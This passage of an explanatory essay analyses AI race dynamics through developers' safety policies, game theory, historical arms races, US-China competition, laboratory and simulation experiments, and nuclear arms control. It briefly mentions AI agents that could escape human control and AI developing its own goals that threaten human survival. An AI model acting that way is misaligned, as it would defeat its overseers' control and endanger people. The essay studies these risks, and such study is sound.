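These models describe how competition could affect rational players. It is harder to establish whether competition affects real companies this way, but two frontier developers have published safety policies that explicitly refer to their competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on the grounds that the rival has already increased the danger and limited what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

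Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause's reasoning resembles the cancellation effect, since a company's own caution achieves less if the danger will exist anyway. But the last condition makes OpenAI's clause milder than the behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer that is behind is willing to be less safe than the leader to win. If every developer followed OpenAI's clause, none could be the first to lower its standards, but a single developer without such a clause could still lead the others to lower theirs almost to its own level.

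Companies may also become less careful without changing their written rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That would fit a race in which each developer gives up a little safety for speed, although better testing tools could also shorten reviews.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its previous policy had committed it to pausing development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge and that an executive had told Time unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

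Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It presents this as a response to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. For AI that could automate much of AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security projects, record all important development work and publish reports on the risks, with outside review.

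The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees this as replacing hard commitments with the company's own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks, but prefers that it do so openly rather than silently. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do, much as each side in Tan's model acts because it expects the other to deploy.

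Anthropic's argument also resembles Tan's saviour premium, because it depends on the company being more careful than those who would overtake it. Anthropic may well be more careful, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that cites its rivals is responding to them or would have wanted more freedom anyway.

Anthropic promises to try to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition is some evidence that rivalry matters to the company. A company that wanted to race whatever others did would have little reason to make such a promise, although the promise requires nothing of Anthropic until the others act. If Anthropic means it, its preferences fit a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

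Other evidence suggests that competition does not always reduce caution. Developers copy one another's precautions as well as their products. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's safety framework influenced how it decides which dangers to track. OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, although its competitors had not agreed to wait. Anthropic discarded three days of training over a safety problem in the same month it gave up its pledge to pause. In autumn 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits.

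These precautions are compatible with the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, so it need not lose the race by pausing if the pause uses up only part of its lead. The pledge that Anthropic dropped could have required a pause of any length, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI, by contrast, could end Astra's delay once it judged its safeguards sufficient. This makes the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe possible, since each improvement in safeguards brings the release of a more dangerous model closer.

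## How misjudging a rival starts and prolongs a race

Much of the behaviour described so far depends on each side's expectations of the other, which are often wrong. In the earlier stag hunt with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state races once it puts the chance of its rival racing above 36%. If the chance is really 20% but nervous analysts put it at 40%, the state races by mistake. The rival then races too, as the analysts feared. Such errors matter less in a prisoner's dilemma, where the state would race anyway, and in chicken, where a state that overestimates its rival's determination gives way.

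### When attack and defence look alike

The security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten another, is sometimes mild. Jervis argues that it becomes severe when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This depends partly on cost. Suppose a state needs only 50 cents of extra forces to offset each dollar its rival adds. If one side adds $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million and so on, and the increases never total more than $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each response is larger than the one before, and the tenth response is over $600 million. A crisis can also turn into a war that neither side wanted if striking first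 is better than waiting.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the truth. Before the First World War, most European leaders thought attack had the advantage, so they hurried to mobilise first. The fighting soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

The other condition is whether a state's preparations show if it plans to attack or only to defend itself. A fortress can keep an army out but cannot be used to invade, so a peaceful state that builds one need not alarm its neighbours, while an aggressor has to buy weapons that look more suspicious. Jervis admits that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is often blurred. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. He combines the two conditions as follows.

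| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell attack from defence | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm like aggressors | A security dilemma, but peaceful states may all be able to feel safe |
| Others can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning | "Doubly stable" |

Advanced AI fits the top row well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers. A data centre that trains models for hospitals could also train them for an army. Even research on making AI obey its operators, which seems purely defensive, could make it a more dependable weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder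 to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

It is less clear that AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could design new biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a second strike depends on. They also report political scientist James Fearon's reply that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says AI is possibly favouring defence in Ukraine, where cheap drones and sensors have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive.

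Superintelligence might create a similar danger even if no particular weapon favoured attack. If the first state to build it could dominate the rest, building it first would matter as much as striking first does in Jervis's theory. As in 1914, a false belief in such an advantage could be enough to create the danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

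None of this requires an arms race in the strict sense. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The competition could still include an arms race in military AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports a similar view from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma.

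### A German bomb, a missile gap and a surprise

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The same fear led many scientists to join the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme that began in 1942. But Germany was not racing, as Belfield and Ruhl explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. By 1944 the United States was spending 0.4% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project.

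Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Continuing on the same grounds is harder to justify after November 1944, when Allied investigators found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project the next month after learning that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb that July and dropped two on Japan in August.

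Rotblat wrote in 1985 that some colleagues had stayed on the project because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers. These reasons did not depend on a German bomb, so evidence that Germany was not building one could not stop the project.

The fear behind the missile gap was better founded. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour, and launched the first satellite. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States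 had about 40 missiles by then. Daniel Ellsberg, who was then a nuclear planner and whose memoir Belfield and Ruhl quote, put the Soviet number at four, all at one site.

The correction did not end the race. Soviet leaders now faced a real gap in America's favour, and in 1962 they sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. The United States had deployed more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967, but the Soviet Union overtook it around 1970. Belfield and Ruhl think better intelligence could have delayed ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It probably could not have prevented them, since both countries were developing ICBMs before the scare.

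Both of Belfield and Ruhl's cases are overestimates, but governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union could not test an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and the agency was still giving its old dates on 20 September. The agency was wrong partly because the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs had passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal. If so, the United States sped up the Soviet bomb by racing against a German bomb that did not exist.

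The surprise also strengthened the case for assuming the worst. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought America would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union built the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". American officials had just misjudged Soviet progress by about four years, so they could not easily dismiss that fear.

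### Secrecy, worst cases and people who gain from alarm

Soviet secrecy hid how close the country was to a bomb in 1949, and a decade later it hid how few missiles the Soviets had. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Belfield and Ruhl, American secrecy made matters worse because officials kept the true state of Soviet forces from the public for years.

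Satellites can't photograph a better algorithm the way they eventually photographed the missile sites. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy something nobody has achieved. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders may underestimate how advanced those companies are.

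When the facts are uncertain, a state that assumes the worst can start a race with a rival that wasn't racing. Assuming the worst can still seem prudent. Suppose that ignoring a real race would do the state ten times as much harm as responding to an imaginary one. It should then respond whenever the chance of a real race is above one in eleven, or about 9%. But this calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If the response makes the rival race, responding to an imaginary race does far more harm than wasting some money.

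Officials can also forget that restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. The memo did not mention the possibility that neither would.

Some people benefit from alarm about a rival. Jervis expects cooperation to be especially hard when a military-industrial lobby wants weapons for its own reasons. The US Air Force, which would operate the new ICBMs, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. The Army and Navy estimates were closer to the truth, but officials sidelined their dissent. Those two services also had an interest, however, because they competed with the Air Force for money.

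AI companies have a similar incentive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes what several of them told the US government as it prepared its AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. The paper argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates a nearly irresistible case against regulation. Rendall and colleagues also find that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

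OpenAI's warning about China may be true, but it is weak evidence that China is racing, because the company would have reason to give it either way.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China is certainly competing in AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, because its leaders do not publicly talk or act as if it were. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

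China's published plans support this view. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Five-Year Plan released in March mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. The government aims to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. VandeHei contrasts this emphasis on widespread use with the American emphasis on building superior AI first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry. Still, widespread use can help pay for more capable models, and a government can leave its most sensitive aims out of its published plans.

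Some Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba has publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". To the blogger, Chinese companies seem to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That may change, because many researchers expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence.

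VandeHei describes Huawei's chips as far behind Nvidia's, but cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. A shortage of chips makes an AI sprint harder, so the absence of one is weak evidence of what China wants. Germany also held back from building an atomic bomb in 1942 because of the cost and time, not because it objected to having one. China may choose differently if its chips improve.

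The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small. VandeHei puts it at about half a year, but acknowledges that nobody can measure it reliably and that every new release changes the estimates. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because one measures time and the other performance.

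A small gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that China is trying to lead. According to Fudan University, Anthropic warned in May 2026 that Chinese developers could get within a few months of American models by exploiting loopholes in export controls, using data centres abroad and training their models on the output of American ones. A country could follow closely in this way without aiming for superintelligence. But the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 surprised Americans partly because the Soviets had copied American work, so the United States cannot assume that a follower is years from matching it.

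American officials often talk as if there were a race. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May 2026 that it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced chips to a country that could copy and "leapfrog" them. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that the United States was racing. Yet Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which a government set on winning above all else would be unlikely to do.

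Chinese officials have been less consistent about the danger than about the benefits. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed American warnings as "fear-mongering", and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned instead that AI could manipulate public opinion and threaten China's political system. VandeHei and a Straits Times columnist (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026) both conclude that Beijing is not very worried about rogue AI. But another Straits Times article, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers.

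Concern has also appeared in Chinese publications close to the state. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should be the top priority. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly improving AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, one expert called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, but the article did not call for a slowdown and may not signal a change in policy.

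President Xi Jinping has said that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, as Chen and Gu (2026) report in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. But a government with a secret programme could say the same. Chinese observers are just as suspicious of American statements, so even a sincere offer of restraint can increase distrust. Forlini reports that calls for a joint slowdown have struck people in China as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and a professor in Hong Kong called Dario Amodei's proposal "self-serving editorializing".

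Public evidence suggests that an open Chinese sprint to superintelligence is unlikely at present. It can't rule out a secret one, because a well-hidden programme would look much like no programme at all. In the example above, a state raced once it put the chance that its rival was racing above 36%, and public evidence is too weak to distinguish a 20% chance from a 40% chance.

In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the common claim that China would press ahead with AI even if the United States held back. He may be right, but we cannot tell from how China behaves while American companies are pressing ahead. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold. The Americans who had predicted a Chinese race would then appear to have been right, and it would be very hard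 to establish whether their predictions had helped to cause it.

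## What experiments and simulated crises show about stopping in time

Experimenters can't rerun the AI race to see what China would do if American companies held back, but they can study similar situations on a small scale by giving many groups the same choice and changing one condition at a time. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on climate change, where people also have to give something up to avert a loss that would hit everyone.

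### Paying to avert a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept the money they had left; otherwise, they risked losing all of that money. The table compares a student who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group with one who pays nothing in a group that fails.

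| Chance of loss if the fund falls short | Kept after paying a fair share | Kept on average after paying nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, failing was sensible, because the expected loss was smaller than the cost of preventing it. The 90% case is more worrying, because half of the groups failed even though success would have left every student far better off.

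These percentages do not transfer to AI, because they depend on how much people can lose. No student could lose more than €40. Someone who could lose their life might gladly pay €20 to avoid a 10% risk.

### A danger line that nobody can locate

Milinski's students knew exactly how much money would make them safe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, economists who study climate agreements, examined what happens when people do not know this. Their *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported that fear of crossing a known danger line can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, much like the stag hunt. Cooperation survived when players were unsure how bad the loss would be but collapsed when they were unsure where the line was.

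Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every member received €0.05 for each chip the group contributed, and lost €15 if the group contributed too few. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only a range, from which a computerised wheel picked the number afterwards. Before contributing, the students told one another what they intended to give.

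| Chips needed | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None (one group had a 7% chance) | 18% |

To see why success disappears so suddenly, suppose a group is about to contribute just enough to be completely safe, and one student considers keeping back a €1 chip. Keeping it saves the student €0.95, because a contributed chip returns €0.05. If the group needs exactly 150 chips, keeping one back costs the student €15. If the number needed could fall anywhere in a range ten chips wide, keeping one back adds 10% to the chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so the student still does better to contribute. If the range is twenty chips wide, the expected cost is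 only €0.75, and the student does better to keep the chip. This becomes the better choice once the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

That one missing chip costs the ten students a combined €7.50 on average, but each of them has the same reason to keep one back. Contributions then fall until the loss is certain, when even the cheap chips are a waste of money. Uncertainty about where the danger line lies therefore puts the group back in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a precise line would give it a stag hunt, in which trust can be enough.

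AI developers face a very blurred line, because nobody knows which capability would lead to a loss of control. Suppose that a developer would lose 50 points in a catastrophe and gains 3 points for each step towards more capable AI. If it knows that one of the next ten steps will be fatal, and each is equally likely, the next step has an expected loss of 5 points, so the developer should stop. If the fatal step could be any of the next fifty, the expected loss is only 1 point, so the developer carries on. After several safe steps, it may also decide that the line is further away than it feared.

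The problem is harder for AI in one respect, because a careful developer cannot undo the damage if another crosses the line, whereas a generous student can make up for a selfish one by contributing extra chips.

Uncertainty does not always ruin cooperation, however. Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a similar game in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five who could contribute money in each of ten rounds. When the amount needed for safety averaged half of a group's money, groups that knew only a wide range contributed about as much as those that knew the exact figure. When it averaged three quarters, uncertainty reduced contributions. Uncertainty about the threshold may therefore do more harm when safety requires a larger sacrifice, as a long halt in AI development would.

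Research may locate the line too late or too imprecisely to help. In an earlier experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues gave groups a surprise warning halfway through the game. A warning that narrowed the range in which the line might lie by 70% had no effect, while one that narrowed it by 90% more than doubled the chance of success. In the newer experiment, the warning also revealed that the danger was closer than the groups had thought, so that they needed around 150 tokens instead of around 100. The groups then contributed more, but each could contribute at most 100 tokens in the five remaining rounds. A group that had contributed 50 before the warning therefore had to give the maximum in every round to reach 150. The attack on Hugging Face was a far vaguer warning than any of these, since it showed that AI agents could cause trouble but not how much more capable they would have to be to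 escape control.

In earlier experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could share how they felt about the game and its prospects, although this did not change how the real free riders behaved.

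Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threat of environmental catastrophe is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need to add penalties of their own, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An agreed limit on AI capabilities could work similarly. If developers could measure those capabilities, everyone would know when somebody had crossed the limit, even though nobody would know whether it was set in the right place.

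### A race in the laboratory

The climate games have no winner, so they leave out the temptation to get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a rival in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which recruited 338 people online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, a safe move took a company forward one step, while an unsafe move took it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front won 100 units, or each company won 50 if they tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the number of unsafe moves the company had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

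In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that always played safe would each finish with 59 units. Two that always played unsafe would each finish with 68, but in the riskiest version each would have a 90% chance of losing them all. Participants often made unsafe moves even in that version. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected fewer unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe moves either.

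The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a participant would do next. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if it had played safe. A security dilemma would look like this to the people in it, although the same copying can also spread restraint when a rival is visibly careful.

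The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just played safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to play unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

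The companies in this game were racing, but a setback harmed only the company that suffered it. Players in the climate games shared the loss but were not racing. An AI race could involve a shared loss too, and we cannot infer from these experiments how people would behave in that case.

### Playing companies and governments

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one large technology company from each country. They spend money on research, negotiate, spy and take secret actions until somebody builds AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then helps determine whether that AI is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in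 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it until the end. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one of them secretly broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories.

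No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the dangers of AI, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in the field or were training to.

Some games did go well, usually because the two governments cooperated. It helped if they recognised the danger early, built up trust and agreed on strict checks, or if the teams paused before anyone reached the most advanced level of AI. Players never stopped once they had reached that level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that each side needs a promise that the other will let it keep its form of government. Otherwise the side that is behind may see the leader's success as a threat to its existence and attack, even if the leader's AI is safe. Almost every game had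 at least one team that championed safety, but this was not enough by itself to make a game go well.

The game's rules explain some of this. Its designers gave each team its own conditions for victory and arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted. They also made technology advance faster than they expected in reality, though they later found the game's pace surprisingly accurate. The same people ran the games, judged what happened when players tried something unusual, and wrote the report. They had completed records for only 17 of the 43 games and give no exact counts for most findings. Players may also have acted as they imagined a ruthless company would.

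OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 suggests that a real company can be more careful than the simulated ones. But Astra was one model among several, and a short delay did not mean giving up the lead for good. The players in the simulations faced a harder decision, because they expected that whichever team released its system first would shape the whole future.

In a real crisis, officials might also ask AI models for advice. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, gave 15 models 1,535 dangerous situations built around simple games, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models chose what was best for both sides together in 61% of cases (47% of prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of stag hunts and 77% of games of chicken). In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to cooperate 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. When the researchers added numerical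 payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, the models became more selfish on average. Telling them that a trusted mediator had privately recommended a move raised the share of good choices by 31 percentage points, the most of any remedy. Letting the players exchange messages made outcomes worse in chicken, because models that expected the other side to give way often refused to do so themselves, and cases in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 26%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and mostly played against copies of themselves, so a government's current AI adviser may not choose in the same way.

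### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cannot show how likely states are to stop an AI race. It had only ten groups in each version of the game, and each student had €15 at risk, whereas a president has to think about generals, voters and a much longer future. Larger stakes might make leaders more careful, but they also make the prize more tempting. The comparisons between versions are more useful than the success rates. Students kept 98% of their pledges when they knew the danger line, but similar students kept only 18% when it was very uncertain, so people who break a promise were not necessarily dishonest when they made it.

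Cooperation is in some ways easier in the laboratory than it would be in the AI race. Every student knew the size of the loss, believed the experimenter and could see that the others had the same information. AI developers and governments disagree about whether a danger line exists, and some would profit from being told that it doesn't.

In other ways, cooperation is harder in the laboratory than it is for governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's students were strangers, identified to one another only by a letter, who made their real contribution once and never had to meet again. They could not inspect one another's accounts before contributing, and they could not fine anyone who broke a pledge. Governments can demand inspections, impose sanctions and withdraw from a deal when another party cheats.

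## How states have limited or given up dangerous weapons and technologies

Governments have more ways to enforce a promise than students in a laboratory have, and they have been trying to use them to limit nuclear weapons since 1946. That year the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions.

### The Baruch Plan

The offer grew out of a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers wrote for the State Department in March 1946. They doubted that inspections alone could stop countries from building bombs in secret, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every plant with a possible military use. The agency would spread the plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

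Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's new atomic energy commission, presented a harsher version in June. His plan left more mining and refining to private industry, threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and proposed abolishing the Security Council veto in atomic matters.

The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan mattered as much as its terms. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and asked for nothing comparable from the Americans. The United States would hand over its bombs last and could keep making more for most of the process. If the deal broke down halfway, the Americans would know where the Soviet uranium was and would still have their bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only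 two bargaining advantages, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States wanted information about both before deciding whether to continue.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have given up its advantage first and then relied on Soviet promises. Historians think Moscow made the proposal mainly for propaganda.

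Rivals can sometimes disarm in small matching steps, so that neither falls far behind if the other stops. Such steps were hard to design in 1946 because the United States had bombs to give up, while the Soviet Union had mostly information, which it could not take back once it had shared it.

Stalin had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have shown American bombers where to strike, and the United States and its allies dominated the UN. He had also committed himself to a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and most expected the United States to stay ahead for years, so they worried little about an arms race. Both governments may therefore have preferred to arm whatever the other did.

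In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, a US proposal to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The number of nuclear bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. But they are encouraged that, within a year of Hiroshima, official American policy was to hand the world's most powerful weapon to an international agency. This happened partly because the bomb was so shocking and a terrible war had just ended. Even hawkish politicians came to support the idea. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a cooperative plan after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

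But much of this support was shallow, and Baruch's team gave up on international control once the Soviet Union rejected terms under which America gave up little. Vanity also played a part, since Baruch rewrote the earlier report partly because he refused to be its "messenger boy". Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this evidence comes from a single episode and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

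According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a country will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in a rival's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible in the 1960s only because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

### Limits between near equals

The superpowers later agreed to several limits, usually after something had changed what each stood to gain or lose.

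| Agreement | What it did | How each side could check | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Linked Washington and Moscow directly | No checks needed | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Test ban, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests except underground | Instruments outside the other's territory | The Cuban crisis and fear of fallout |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Froze the number of missile launchers and limited missile defences | Satellites | Rough parity and better satellites |
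| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned land-based intermediate-range missiles | Satellites and inspections at agreed sites | New Soviet leaders, cost and less risky inspections |
| START, 1991 | Cut long-range forces to 6,000 counted warheads each | Satellites and many kinds of inspection | The end of the Cold War and Soviet economic trouble |

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. Afterwards they easily agreed to set up a hotline, because it cost little and gave neither side an advantage. A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on. Each side could detect explosions in the air from far away, but distinguishing a small underground test from an earthquake might require a visit to the site. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no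 more than three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

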